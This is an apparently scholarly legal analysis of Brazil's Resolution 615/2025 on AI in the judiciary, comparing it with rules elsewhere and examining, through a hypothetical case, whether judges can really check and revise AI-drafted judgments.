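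A reference to "article 17 of the CNJ's AI resolution" is ambiguous without the year. Resolution 615 also has an article 17, but it lists criteria for deciding whether to update the risk categories, such as harm to vulnerable groups, low transparency and results that are hard to reverse, and does not address user autonomy. Article 19 has also changed subject, from explaining a tool's steps to the use of LLMs.

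### The drafts of 2024

Two drafts show how the CNJ arrived at this text. The earlier one is undated, but it probably came before the public hearing of 25 to 27 September 2024, which the later texts mention and its preamble does not. It would have amended the 2020 resolution rather than replacing it. A working group approved the later draft, CNJ (2024), on 12 December.

| | Earlier draft | December draft | Resolution 615 |
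|---|---|---|---|
| User autonomy | Article 17, with its grammar corrected | Article 32 in its final wording | Same as December |
| Banned tools | Those that prevent human review of data and results, or create "absolute binding" | Those that prevent human review of data and results, or create "absolute dependence" | Those that prevent human review of results, or create "absolute dependence" |
| Generative AI used to write a decision | Footnote required | Mention optional, internal log required | Same as December |
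| Private chatbot subscriptions | Banned unless an AI committee authorised them | Allowed if the court offers no tailored tool | Same as December |
| Breaches | Investigation and possible punishment | Monitoring without disciplinary character | Same as December |

Between the drafts, users gained rights over their tools, and judges and staff lost several duties. The documents do not explain why. Many judges were already using chatbots, and the CNJ may have thought that they would ignore strict rules or hide their use. This is a guess, and comments at the hearing, which came from lawyers, experts and the public as well as judges, may also have influenced the changes.

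Dropping the footnote requirement is probably the change that matters most to the parties. A footnote would have given Marina's lawyer a reason to compare the judgment with the file and look for gaps. But so many judges now use AI at work that a great many judgments would carry the same footnote, whether the judge had asked a chatbot to correct punctuation or let it choose the result. A better rule would have required judges to state what they had used AI for.

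The earlier draft dropped the duty to choose techniques that can explain their steps, and Resolution 615 did not restore it. The resolution defines explainability as a clear understanding of how the AI reaches its "decisions", "whenever technically possible". This qualification probably made it much easier to allow LLMs.

### What the neighbouring articles add

Article 10, item I, bans tools that prevent human review of the results they propose, and tools that make the user absolutely dependent on a result "without possibility of alteration or review". Those closing words limit the second ban to what the tool technically allows, although "dependence" alone might also cover a judge who has forgotten how to work without software. The second ban therefore does not apply to a tool with an edit button, even if no judge ever uses the button.

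The December draft would also have banned tools that prevented people from reviewing the data the tools used. The CNJ left those words out of the final article 10 but kept the right to review data in article 32. A tool that hides its data therefore breaches article 32, but article 10 does not ban it outright. The difference matters because a court must discontinue a banned tool and record the reasons in Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for registering AI systems.

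People who rely on the English version may miss this difference. In the translation on the Council of Europe's site, the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025, of March 11, 2025* (2025), article 10 still covers the review of data, as it did in the December draft.

Article 10, item II, bans tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending when the prediction forms part of the reasons for a decision. The score in the Wisconsin and Utah trials uses a person's criminal history to predict new crimes, so it would probably fall under this ban if a Brazilian judge relied on it. Brazil therefore rejects some risk scores even when judges are free to disregard them, yet it permits tools that draft whole judgments. The risk to the judge's independence cannot explain this difference, because a draft affects the entire decision while a score affects only one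 prediction. Concern about discrimination is a more likely explanation, since a judge's freedom to disagree does not solve the problems that profiling people raises.

Article 19 permits judges and staff to use LLMs to help with management and decision-making, preferably through access that the court provides and monitors. If the court has no LLM tool trained and customised for judicial work, they may subscribe to one privately. They must then take training, and they may not give an outside tool confidential documents without anonymising them or otherwise protecting the data. An LLM may not decide cases autonomously without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review, and the judge remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.

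This is the closest the resolution comes to regulating judges' conduct, and it partly answers the criticism that article 32 regulates only the tool. If Marina's judge signed the draft without checking it, he would breach the verification requirement. But the resolution does not specify what verification involves, so he could read the draft twice and confirm that the precedent exists without opening the file.

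Article 19 also contains the rules on optional disclosure and automatic logging. A court's system probably could not log a conversation on a judge's private account. Article 19 requires judges to report their use of private subscriptions to the court, and managers to report their staff's use, but these reports are not automatic logs. Most courts in the CNJ's November 2025 survey had no automatic log even for official tools.

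Article 33 requires courts to tell outside users about AI in the services they receive, and to explain that its proposals are advisory and non-binding. Courts can do this through notices and guides, so Marina might read on the court's website that it uses AI and never learn that a tool had drafted her dismissal. The resolution's preamble refers to "full transparency and publicity" for generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with leaving disclosure to the judge.

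Under article 34, AI systems used in courts must require human supervision and let the competent judge modify anything the AI produces, "whenever appropriate". In 2020 the systems only had to permit a judge's supervision, so "require" is an improvement. The phrase "whenever appropriate" is less clear, because the article gives no example of when it would be inappropriate for a judge to modify a draft of her own decision.

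Article 2 makes human participation and supervision at every stage one of the foundations of AI in the courts, but it has an exception for auxiliary tools, including those that support decisions. The earlier draft had no such exception. The better reading of the exception is that a human need not take part in every stage of such a tool's development and use. A lawyer could argue that it exempts draft judgments from supervision, but articles 19 and 34 would then make little sense.

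### When a draft becomes a conclusion

An annex sorts tools into high and low risk, and two of its entries conflict over draft judgments. Entry BR4 classifies tools that produce "support texts" for judicial acts as low risk, as long as the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and produces the final version. Entry AR4 classifies tools as high risk if they form conclusions about how a legal rule or precedent applies to specific facts, including how much compensation someone should receive.

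The draft in Marina's case is a support text, but it also concludes that she loses under a particular precedent because she has not proved receipt. Almost any complete draft judgment applies law to facts, so it could fit both entries.

The obligations depend on which entry applies. High-risk tools need regular audits, continuous monitoring and an impact assessment with public findings, while low-risk tools need only periodic monitoring and review. Articles 19 and 20 also forbid the use of private or external LLMs for high-risk purposes. If AR4 covered every draft that reached a conclusion, judges could hardly use commercial models for judgments, but AR4 would apply to almost nothing if BR4 covered every draft that a judge later signed.

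The most useful test is probably whether the judge's instructions include the result. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a São Paulo judge, decides before he asks a chatbot for a draft, which clearly fits BR4. When his colleague Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho enters only a general prompt in a repetitive claim, the chatbot produces a conclusion before he has reached one, and AR4 seems to describe that better. He checks the draft later, which makes the practice less dangerous, but AR4 contains no exception for checked conclusions.

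The earlier CNJ draft was clearer here because its low-risk category required the judge to decide the preliminary questions and the merits. The final wording asks for texts based on the judge's instructions, "especially the decisions" on those matters, which leaves unclear whether the judge must decide first or only give instructions. If instructions are enough, "Write a judgment for this file" could qualify.

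Two other low-risk entries widen the gap. BR5 covers any task that prepares for a high-risk one, so a court could describe a tool's conclusion as preparation for the judge's own. BR1 covers summaries if a person supervises them. Assessing evidence is high risk under AR2, but summarising a file also involves judging which evidence is worth mentioning. The summary that omitted the e-mail would therefore usually count as low risk, although it did more harm than the draft's legal reasoning.

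The court that develops or buys a tool rates its risk, usually during testing. But the same chatbot can be used to write up a decision the judge has already made or to make the decision itself, and a single rating cannot capture both uses. Courts also have a reason to prefer the low rating, because it brings less work. In the November 2025 survey, courts rated few projects as high risk, and at least 50 of the 56 text generators had no such rating. Some of these may write only routine orders, so the figure does not prove that the courts misclassified them.

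The CNJ's National Committee on AI in the Judiciary can settle the conflict. It can reclassify a tool on its own initiative or on a reasoned request, and it must review the high-risk list at least once a year.

### The meaning of "data"

Articles 17 and 32 both let users review the data used to prepare the tool's output. This could mean the material the tool used in a particular case, such as Marina's file and the precedents it retrieved, or the data used to train the tool.

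The wording suggests that the data in question are the case material, because both articles refer to data used to prepare a particular output. When the CNJ meant training data, it usually said so. Article 13 of the 2020 resolution refers to data used in "the training process", and article 14 requires courts to keep a copy of the dataset for each version of a model. The 2025 resolution refers elsewhere to data for "development or training".

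Two points support the broader reading. In 2020 many court tools were classifiers that learned from labelled examples, so a wrong label in the training data could explain a wrong proposal. Both drafts of article 10 also required human review of the data throughout a tool's "training, development and use", which includes training data. But a judge cannot read the training data of a commercial LLM, and its maker might not disclose it. A right that required this would be impossible to honour. That may be why the CNJ removed the word from the ban, although it gave no reason.

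Even the narrower right would not help the judge catch every omission. If the tool stopped reading Marina's file at page 140, a list of the pages it used would alert him that page 143 was missing. But if the tool read all 180 pages and left the e-mail out of the summary, the data it used are the whole file. He can review them only by reading the file himself, which he could do without this right.

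### The meaning of "method"

Article 32 gives users access to the AI's premises and method. This is straightforward for a risk score. A court could print the method for Kentucky's 24-point checklist on one page, and a judge could recalculate the score by hand.

For an LLM, "method" could mean at least four things. It could mean a general account of how such models predict text, which is accurate but identical for every case, so it would not help a judge check any of them. It could mean the numerical calculations behind a draft, which are the method most literally, but which no judge could read as reasons. It could mean the model's own explanation of its draft, which might not be accurate. Or it could mean a record of which model and version the court used, what instructions it gave and which documents it supplied.

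The last meaning is the most workable. Under it, Marina's judge could find out whether someone had instructed the tool to summarise only the parties' main arguments, which could explain the missing e-mail. Article 21 already requires case-management systems to list the AI models in use and their versions. But article 20 requires the systems that courts buy to offer the option of not storing prompts, or of deleting them. Using that option protects confidential information but leaves no way to find out later what the tool was told to do.

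"Premises" is easier to apply. The draft dismissing Marina's claim rests on the premise that nothing in the file proves receipt. If the tool listed that premise separately, with the documents it had checked, the judge would at least know what to test.

The articles on explainability require only what is "technically possible", but article 32 has no such limit. Read literally, it would bar a court from using a tool whose method the court could not show. A court would probably reply that article 32 must be read together with the other articles, and that argument is likely to prevail because the resolution expressly allows LLMs.

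### Whose autonomy

An internal user is any judge, court employee or collaborator who develops or uses the system. The autonomy in articles 17 and 32 may therefore belong to an intern or a programmer as well as to a judge.

Suppose an assistant in the judge's office runs Marina's file through the tool, corrects two sentences and passes the draft on. As the internal user, she has had every right that article 32 grants, and could inspect, correct and reject the content. The judge has not used the system and may believe that his assistant wrote the text. US judges have had to withdraw rulings after a clerk or intern used a chatbot, which shows how easily this can happen.

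Article 32 also protects the "final authority" of internal users, but an assistant has no final authority over a judgment. The phrase makes sense only if each person keeps the authority that comes with their post. The CNJ gave this reading some support in 2025, when it added to the definition of internal users that they may have different profiles depending on their post and field.

Article 34 fills part of the gap by giving the competent judge the power to modify the output, no matter who ran the tool. But the judge has to know the output exists to use that power well, and no article expressly requires the assistant to tell him. He could check the internal log, if the court keeps one, but a short rule requiring staff to mark AI-generated text before it reaches the judge would be much simpler.

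### From punishment to monitoring

Under article 26 of the 2020 resolution, anyone who developed or used a system in breach of its rules faced an investigation and, where appropriate, punishment. The article set no penalties and did not say who would investigate. Under article 40 of the 2025 resolution, the National Committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character". Monitoring may show that an audit is needed, and the committee may refer problems to the competent body for action, but the article does not oblige it to refer even a serious breach.

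Other late changes went in the same direction. The December draft let the committee report *faltas*, a word that suggests misconduct, while the final text refers to *desconformidades*, cases of non-compliance. The draft also made judges with private subscriptions report regularly to the local *corregedoria*, the office that oversees judges' conduct. The final text has them report to their court instead. The CNJ also limited voting on the committee to members from the judiciary and the CNJ itself, a restriction not in the December draft. Representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote.

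A good argument for the softer approach is that the committee depends on courts to report their mistakes, and people report fewer of them when they expect punishment. Article 42 gives courts 72 hours after identifying an "adverse event" to report it, and a judge who discovered an invented precedent in his own ruling would be more willing to report it if the first response were a correction. The risk is that a judge who never checks anything has little to fear from a committee that cannot discipline him.

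Article 44 leaves other laws in force, however, and the CNJ can still discipline judges under its general powers. A judge who repeatedly signed drafts without reading them could therefore face disciplinary action, but someone would have to refer the case or start separate proceedings.

The 2025 resolution also deals better with faulty tools. The committee can set a deadline for correcting a breach and decide how often courts must audit their tools. The bar association and prosecutors can see impact assessments when there are signs that a tool has violated fundamental rights, and they can ask the committee to consider an audit. The 2020 text mostly relied on courts to correct their own systems. On the whole, the CNJ replaced a vague threat against individuals with more specific powers over software. That makes sense for a tool that omits attachments in every file, but it does little about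 a judge who ignores a good tool's warnings.

Neither resolution voids a judgment when someone breaks the rules on AI, and neither gives Marina her own complaint procedure. She can appeal under the ordinary law, where she needs to show that the judge overlooked the e-mail on page 143. She doesn't need to prove that software wrote the dismissal, because the oversight would be an equally good ground of appeal if he had written every word himself.

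## Non-binding in law and non-binding in practice

Costa, the judge with the monthly target, had no duty to follow the draft that dismissed Marina's claim, because article 32 of Brazil's Resolution 615 made it non-binding. He knew the draft was wrong but signed it because correcting it would have taken an hour. Many courts outside Brazil also rely on AI proposals being non-binding. But a rule that leaves judges free to reject a proposal can have little effect on whether they reject it.

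### Legal force and practical force

The law can give a tool's proposal one of four positions. The table applies them to the draft in Marina's case.

| Position | What the judge may do with the draft |
|---|---|
| Forbidden as a basis for decision | Nothing; he has to decide without it |
| Free to ignore | Adopt it, change it or delete it, and give reasons only for his own decision |
| Follow or explain | Dismiss the claim, or grant it and also state why he rejected the draft |
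| Binding | Dismiss the claim |

Judges already have to give reasons for every decision, so "follow or explain" adds a duty only when they depart from the recommendation. A judge who grants Marina's claim against a recommendation to dismiss it must justify both the judgment and the departure. Kentucky's bail recommendation worked roughly this way, although a few words on the telephone were enough to explain a departure.

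None of the rules compared below makes a tool's output about a case binding, but software already assigns cases to judges with binding effect. *AI and Judicial Independence* (Popotas, 2026) describes a pending dispute over Poland's automated case-allocation system. In March 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that such a system may work without human involvement if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference.

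Practical force is the influence a proposal has through habit, time pressure, incentives or fear of blame, and it varies independently of legal force. Costa was free to ignore his draft, but it still had strong practical force. Even a forbidden proposal can have practical force. If a judge asks a chatbot on his own phone how to decide and then writes up the answer in his own words, he has broken the ban, but nobody could tell from the judgment. Flórez Rojas (2025) discusses a broader version of this concern in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, using the sociologist Aneesh's term "algocracy". In a 2016 article, Danaher used the term for the way algorithms structure public decisions so that people have less input and less chance to contest them, even though no machine has seized power.

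A CNJ recommendation that courts follow in practice can later become binding in law. Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, argues that Brazilian judges and court staff comply with the council's texts almost automatically and seldom consider whether a text binds them. His main example is a protocol for judging with attention to gender, which the CNJ recommended in 2022 and made mandatory in 2023. According to Ramos, some judges now claim to apply the protocol in cases it does not fit.

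In February 2025 the CNJ censured a judge who had let a prosecutor make misogynistic remarks at a jury trial, and counted his failure to follow the protocol against him. The case concerned how he ran a hearing, so it does not show that the CNJ punishes judges for the results they reach. But a judge who has seen one recommendation become an enforceable duty has reason to treat the next one, including a recommendation to use a particular tool, as a duty from the start. Ramos gives examples but does not measure how common this attitude is.

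European law already recognises that pressure can threaten judges' independence even when they have no duty to decide a certain way. A Polish law let the minister of justice choose which judges could stay on past retirement age, but it gave judges no instructions about any case. Popotas recounts that the EU's Court of Justice still found a breach, because the rules did not protect judges from possible direct or indirect influence on their decisions. It is an open question whether the same reasoning could apply to pressure from a court's own targets and software.

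### What the rules let a judge do

China, the European Union and Brazil all leave a judge free to ignore a tool's proposal. In *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from ever deciding in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results are only a supplementary reference, and whoever makes the decision remains responsible for it. Users may also decline to use AI or stop using it at any time, which Brazil's article 32 does not spell out. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's president, Zhang Jun, told China's legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role. The opinions are not legislation, and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government classes them as guidance.

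The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it mainly regulates the tool. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* (Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, 2025) explains that Annex III treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, monitor them and override or reverse their output. It also includes a warning against automation bias. The tool that summarised Marina's file would probably be high-risk under the Act because it helps the judge interpret the facts, whereas Brazil's annex would usually classify it as low-risk.

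The European duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to tools for courts.

A judge in England and Wales may also reject any proposal, but has less freedom to accept one. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires judges always to read the underlying documents, since AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". A judge who followed this rule would reach page 143 of Marina's file, whereas a judge who followed Brazil's vaguer duty to verify an LLM's output might not. Summaries save much less time if the judge must read the documents too, but the guidance still lists summarising as a potentially useful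 task.

It advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. That reason could stop applying as models improve, and may already not apply to many routine questions. The duty to read the documents would still apply because it does not depend on how good the tool is.

The English judiciary issued a position statement in October 2026. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes its rule that AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. The statement supplements the 2025 guidance, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026).

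One tool used in England puts little pressure on judges to accept its proposals. In New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), Sir Colin Birss, the judge who leads on AI, describes the tool, which helps to anonymise judgments. A judge first writes the judgment in the usual way, and the tool then suggests changes that the judge can accept or reject. By then the judge knows the case and has decided it, and rejecting a suggestion presumably takes little effort. Costa was just as free in law to reject his draft, but doing so would have taken him an hour.

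Colombia goes further and treats some requests to a chatbot as improper. In January 2023, a judge hearing an appeal about an autistic boy's healthcare costs asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions and copied the answers into his ruling. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether the judge or the chatbot had decided the case. It let the ruling stand because the judge had decided the result and his reasons before he used ChatGPT.

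The test is good, but the proof seems weak. The court's synopsis relies on the order of the ruling, in which the judge stated his thesis, set out the law and a precedent, resolved the case and only then announced his questions to ChatGPT. But a judge who asked the chatbot first could still put the questions at the end of the ruling. A timestamped log would be much better evidence.

The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, summarises what the judgment requires. A decision made by AI without the judge's own assessment is invalid. Judges may ask descriptive questions of a tool that is neither specialised in Colombian law nor authorised for the courts, but may not ask it how to resolve a case. They must tell the parties that they used AI, explain why, and identify where its results appear in the decision. The constitutional court called the disclosure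 in the boy's case only partial, even though the judge had printed his questions and the chatbot's answers.

Two Indian states forbid judges to use a tool's proposal on the merits. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy for the state's lower courts that bars judges from using AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment under any circumstances, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Courts there must also audit their use of AI, and judges who break the policy may face disciplinary action, according to the summary in Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*.

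In 2026 the Gujarat High Court banned the use of AI for making decisions and drafting judgments, even if a judge reviews the text afterwards, as Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment* reports. The ban is unusual in that it does not depend on how well a judge can review a draft. But judges may still use AI to identify precedents and extract the principle on which a ruling rests, according to The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy*. This leaves a gap on the legal side, because a tool that selects the precedents can influence the result considerably without drafting any of the judgment.

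UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) offer recommendations to courts around the world. According to Odisha Plus (2025), the guidelines state that commercial general-purpose LLMs are not reliable sources of information or adequate for legal analysis, and recommend verifying every output.

| Rule | May a judge have a tool propose the result? | What the rule adds |
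|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Yes, with limits on outside LLMs | The judge must verify and review the output |
| China, 2022 opinions | Yes, as a supplementary reference | Users may refuse to use AI |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with a high-risk tool | People must be able to override the output |
| England and Wales, 2025 guidance and 2026 statement | Not recommended with public chatbots | The judge must read the documents and approve every output |
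| Colombia, T-323 | Not with an unauthorised general chatbot | The judge must tell the parties how AI contributed |
| Kerala, 2025 policy | No | Courts must audit the use of AI |
| Gujarat, 2026 policy | No | Later review by a judge does not make a draft acceptable |
| UNESCO, 2025 guidelines | Not recommended with general-purpose LLMs | Judges should verify every output |

All of these rules let a judge reject a proposal. They differ much more in what a judge may accept, and on what conditions. Those conditions matter more to Marina than the power to reject, because her claim failed when two judges accepted a bad draft.

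### From "may depart" to "will depart"

The argument for relying on a non-binding rule has three premises:

1. The law allows the judge to depart from the proposal.
2. A judge whom the law allows to depart is able to depart.
3. A judge who is able to depart will do so when the proposal is wrong.
4. So a non-binding proposal leaves the judge's autonomy intact.

The first premise is true under all the rules above, at least on paper, but it can become less true without anyone amending them. A court president might start asking for a written explanation whenever a judge departs from a draft, which would turn "free to ignore" into "follow or explain". Popotas warns that the threat of liability may also push judges towards relying on AI recommendations. Whether it does depends on what judges are liable for. A judge who answers only for errors made after departing from a tool is safer following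 it, while one who also answers for errors copied from the tool has a reason to check its output.

The second premise confuses permission to depart from a draft with the ability to do so. To depart from a draft, a judge needs access to the file, time to read it, the skill to assess it and a practical way of changing the text. Costa had all of these except time. He could have found the hour by missing his target, so he was able to depart only in the limited sense that a person on a low wage is able to refuse overtime. A court can grant permission without spending anything, but it may need more judges or lower targets before its judges are able to use that permission.

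The third premise requires the judge to notice that the proposal is wrong. Lima had time, had no target to meet, and was willing to disagree with the draft, but she dismissed Marina's claim because nothing in the summary gave her a reason to disagree. The premise also leaves out the opposite mistake, where a judge departs from a correct proposal. When judges in Virginia overrode a risk tool, some of their overrides may have reflected bias against Black defendants.

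Failures at each step add up. Suppose a tool produces 100 wrong drafts, and the law allows the judge to reject them all. He has time to open the file in 80 cases. He finds the error in 60% of those, which is 48, and rewrites the judgment in 75% of those, which is 36. The other 64 wrong drafts become judgments. If the court lowered his target so that he could open every file and correct every error he found, he would correct 60. He would still miss the errors in the other 40, and more time might not reveal them.

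On these invented numbers, the court could still be more accurate with the tool than without it. If the tool errs in 5 of every 100 cases, and the judge corrects 36% of those errors without introducing any of his own, about 3 judgments in 100 are still wrong. A judge working alone might get 10 in 100 wrong. The argument can therefore fail as a defence of the judge's autonomy even where the tool makes the court more accurate.

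The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because the third premise is about getting cases right and the conclusion is about who decides them and why. Suppose a tool's drafts are always right and a judge signs them unread. He never fails to correct a wrong proposal, because there are none, so the third premise holds. But he has not assessed any of the cases, and the parties have not had the hearing described earlier. Lima's case is the reverse, since she failed to correct a wrong proposal but still decided for reasons she held.

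### What legal freedom still secures

A rule that relies on the judge's freedom to depart from the tool's output can also do harm. It makes a poor tool easier to approve, because a court can answer doubts about the tool's accuracy by saying that a judge has the last word. When an error gets through, the court can then blame the judge who signed the decision, even though the court chose the tool, set the target and may have known that nobody had time to check.

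This is a serious objection to the idea that the rule is enough, but a much less convincing reason to abandon the rule, because a binding proposal would take away several things that Marina can use now.

Appeal is the most important of them. If the draft were binding, Marina's judge would have decided correctly by following it, and the appeal court could only ask whether he had done so. Because the draft is non-binding, the appeal court can ask whether the evidence supports the dismissal. It can then consider the e-mail on page 143, if somebody finds it.

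A Colombian case illustrates this kind of review. According to El Cronista, defence lawyers in a trial for sexual offences found a draft conviction in the digital court file before the closing arguments. It contained an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence, and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court held that the draft compromised the judge's impartiality and made the last stage of the trial meaningless. The problem was the draft's timing more than the software, since a draft at that stage would be objectionable whoever wrote it. The lawyers were also lucky to see the draft, because most parties see only the signed judgment.

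Legal freedom also means that a person has to answer for the decision. Birss, who used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, said that he was "taking full personal responsibility" for what he put in it. He could reasonably do so because, as Legal Cheek reports, he already knew the answer to the task he gave it and could recognise an acceptable one. The same statement from Lima would be worth less to Marina, because Lima, though also answerable for the judgment, could not tell that the summary had left out the e-mail.

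It is fair to hold judges responsible for an error only if they had a real chance to find it. The English guidance makes this responsibility more concrete by requiring judges to read the documents and to discuss staff's use of AI with them. But if a court adopts such a duty without changing its targets, judges will have to either fall behind or break the rule.

Banning AI proposals would avoid some of these problems and create others. Flórez Rojas reports Danaher's view that neither resisting algorithmic systems nor accommodating them solves the problem without sacrificing something else of value, such as efficiency or consistency. A ban on AI drafts would mean longer waits in a court with millions of pending cases, and judges who used chatbots anyway would have a strong reason to hide it. Kerala and Gujarat threaten judges with discipline, but they can't enforce a ban on private use without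 detecting that use.

The rule that AI output does not bind judges is therefore worth keeping as a minimum. It lets them correct an error, but courts need other measures to make correction likely.

### A binding precedent in a non-binding draft

Article 927 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure makes certain precedents binding on judges. Suppose one of them is the precedent in Marina's case, under which a customer owes the monthly fee until the provider receives notice. The tool that retrieves this precedent has no legal authority over the judge, but its draft now in effect presents the outcome as required by law.

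The draft contains three claims with different legal status. The first is that a precedent exists and sets a particular rule, the second is that Marina's case fits the part of the rule under which she still owes the fee, and the third is that she must therefore lose. If the first is true, the judge has to apply the precedent. The second depends on whether the company received her notice. The tool has no authority on that question, so the judge is free to reject the second and third claims. Once he reads the e-mail, the precedent requires him to depart from the draft and decide for Marina.

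The danger is that the tool's view of the facts can seem as binding as the precedent it cites. A judge who would readily reject a chatbot's opinion may hesitate to reject a text that cites a binding precedent, because a mistake could look like defiance of a higher court.

Article 489 requires a judge to justify applying a precedent as well as departing from one. In practice, the draft removes that balance because it already contains the reasons for applying the precedent. If the company's lawyer cites the precedent and the judge thinks the case is different, the judge has to write the distinction himself. The proposal therefore comes close to "follow or explain", although he is still free to ignore it and no rule on AI has changed its legal status.

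The tool may also fail to find a binding precedent. The judge must still follow that precedent, and its absence from the draft is no excuse for missing it. The clerks who work with Victor now check whether the suggested precedent fits, but that check would not reveal a missing one.

### An alert to a supervisor

A tool can also pressure a judge without proposing anything. Article 10 of the Chinese opinions supports AI that warns when a decision deviates from the usual "adjudicative criteria". The opinions list this use under court management, alongside tools for finding judicial irregularities and preventing corruption. Such a system could, for example, compare each judgment with similar past cases and alert the judge's supervisor when the result is unusual.

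The alert binds no one. Article 5 makes AI results a supplementary reference for supervision and management as well as for judging, so a supervisor may ignore the alert too. The past cases therefore count as free to ignore on the four-position scale. But a judge who knows that each unusual decision will send an alert to someone with influence over his career has a reason to avoid such decisions. The opinions do not specify who receives an alert, whether the judge has to answer it, or whether it can affect his evaluation, and how much the system constrains judges in practice depends mostly on those details.

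Article 5's right to refuse AI may not help a judge whom an AI system monitors. The right belongs to the "users" of a system, and the user of a monitoring system is arguably the supervisor who reads the alerts. Brazil's article 32 has a similar limit, because it protects people who use or develop a tool and would not clearly cover a judge whom the tool only monitors.

Supervisors have good reasons to look for unusual decisions. Two customers with the same evidence should get the same result, and a judge who always favours one company may be taking bribes. Supervisors could look for such patterns in court statistics long before they had AI. But a decision that triggers an alert because it differs from others may still be correct.

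Suppose 100 customers claim to have cancelled, and 95 of the files contain no proof that the company received notice. In the other five, the proof is somewhere in the attachments. Earlier judges dismissed nearly all such claims, so the system treats dismissal as normal. A judge who reads every file grants the five good claims and triggers five alerts. A second judge relies on summaries, dismisses all 100 claims and triggers no alerts. A supervisor who looked only at the alerts would question the first judge, who made no mistakes, and miss the second judge's five errors.

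The effect would be much weaker if the system alerted only the judge, before he signed. He could then check whether he had overlooked something and keep his decision if he had not. Supervisors could still look for corruption by examining patterns across many closed cases. But if the supervisor receives each alert while the case is open and asks the judge about it, the judge has to follow the earlier cases or explain himself, even if under every written rule the system's output is still only a reference.

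## What it takes to revise a proposal and its data

Article 32 of Brazil's Resolution 615 reserves final authority for the people who use an AI tool. Fernandes and Fachin (2025), in *Inteligência artificial e Poder Judiciário*, conclude from this that AI cannot replace a judge. They read the rule correctly, but permission to edit a proposal is not enough for judges to find its errors, and they can correct only the errors they find.

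Revisability is the judge's ability to inspect, correct and replace both a proposal and the data behind it. In practice it depends on five conditions:

1. The judge can see the sources behind the proposal, including those the tool passed over.
2. The judge can understand how the sources bear on the result.
3. The judge can change the sources the tool works from, as well as the text it produces.
4. The judge has time to do all this.
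5. The judge has reason to do it, which takes both a cue that something may be wrong and a workplace that does not punish the extra hour.

A judge hardly needs any of the five conditions when a tool corrects spelling, but needs all of them when it drafts a dismissal, because one missing condition can be enough to let an error through. Costa had every condition except time, and Lima had time but no cue.

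### Editing Marina's draft

Suppose Marina's judge takes the draft seriously and makes twenty changes. He corrects a date, cuts a pompous paragraph, adds a sentence on the burden of proof and softens a remark about Marina's carelessness. The text is now much more his own, and a court that counted edits to check whether its judges review drafts would rate him well. But Marina still loses, because none of his changes brought in the e-mail on page 143.

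| Condition | What Marina's judge has | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| See the sources | A half-page summary, and 180 pages if he opens the file | A list of the pages the tool used and skipped |
| Understand their bearing | An argument that nothing proves receipt | The documents the tool checked before it made that claim |
| Change them | A text he can edit | A way to add page 143 and redo whatever depends on it |
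| Time | Less than an hour for the whole case | Enough minutes to go through the attachments |
| Reason | A target that counts finished cases | A cue to look, and no penalty for looking |

Even if he finds the e-mail, he has to do more than insert a sentence, because the draft's account of the facts, its use of the precedent and its result are all based on the company never having received notice. He can rewrite these parts himself, or add the e-mail to the tool's material and ask for a new draft. The result may then be in Marina's favor, but paragraphs he had already checked may also have changed, so he has to compare the two versions or start checking again.

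### Three kinds of data

The resolution is not entirely clear about what it means by "data", which for a judge can refer to three things. The case file is everything the parties and the court have put on record, here 180 pages. The retrieved documents are the passages and precedents that the tool selected for this particular answer. The training data are the texts used to train the model, mostly long before Marina filed her suit.

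A tool can lose a document at several steps between the case file and its answer. Depieri and Meier describe how Victor, the Supreme Federal Court's older matching tool, processes each appeal. It turns scanned images into text, splits the case into separate files, classifies each file by type and compares the appeal with the court's most common legal issues. The court reported that Victor classifies documents with 94.13% accuracy. At that rate, it would misclassify two or three documents in a case of 40. Newer tools probably do better, but many still have to extract and select text before an LLM writes anything.

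The tool could therefore have missed the e-mail in Marina's file because the scan was poor, because it filed the e-mail as a routine attachment, or because the e-mail's wording did not resemble the search. In these cases, page 143 would be missing from a list of the passages the tool retrieved, and a judge who compared that list with the file's index could notice the gap. The LLM could also have received the e-mail but left it out of the summary. Page 143 would then be on the list, and the judge would have to open it to see that it mattered.

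Judges can inspect the case file if they have time. The retrieved documents are much quicker to inspect, if the tool displays them, and reading them is the best way to catch a precedent that does not support the draft. But a judge who reads only those documents is relying on the tool's selection of what was relevant.

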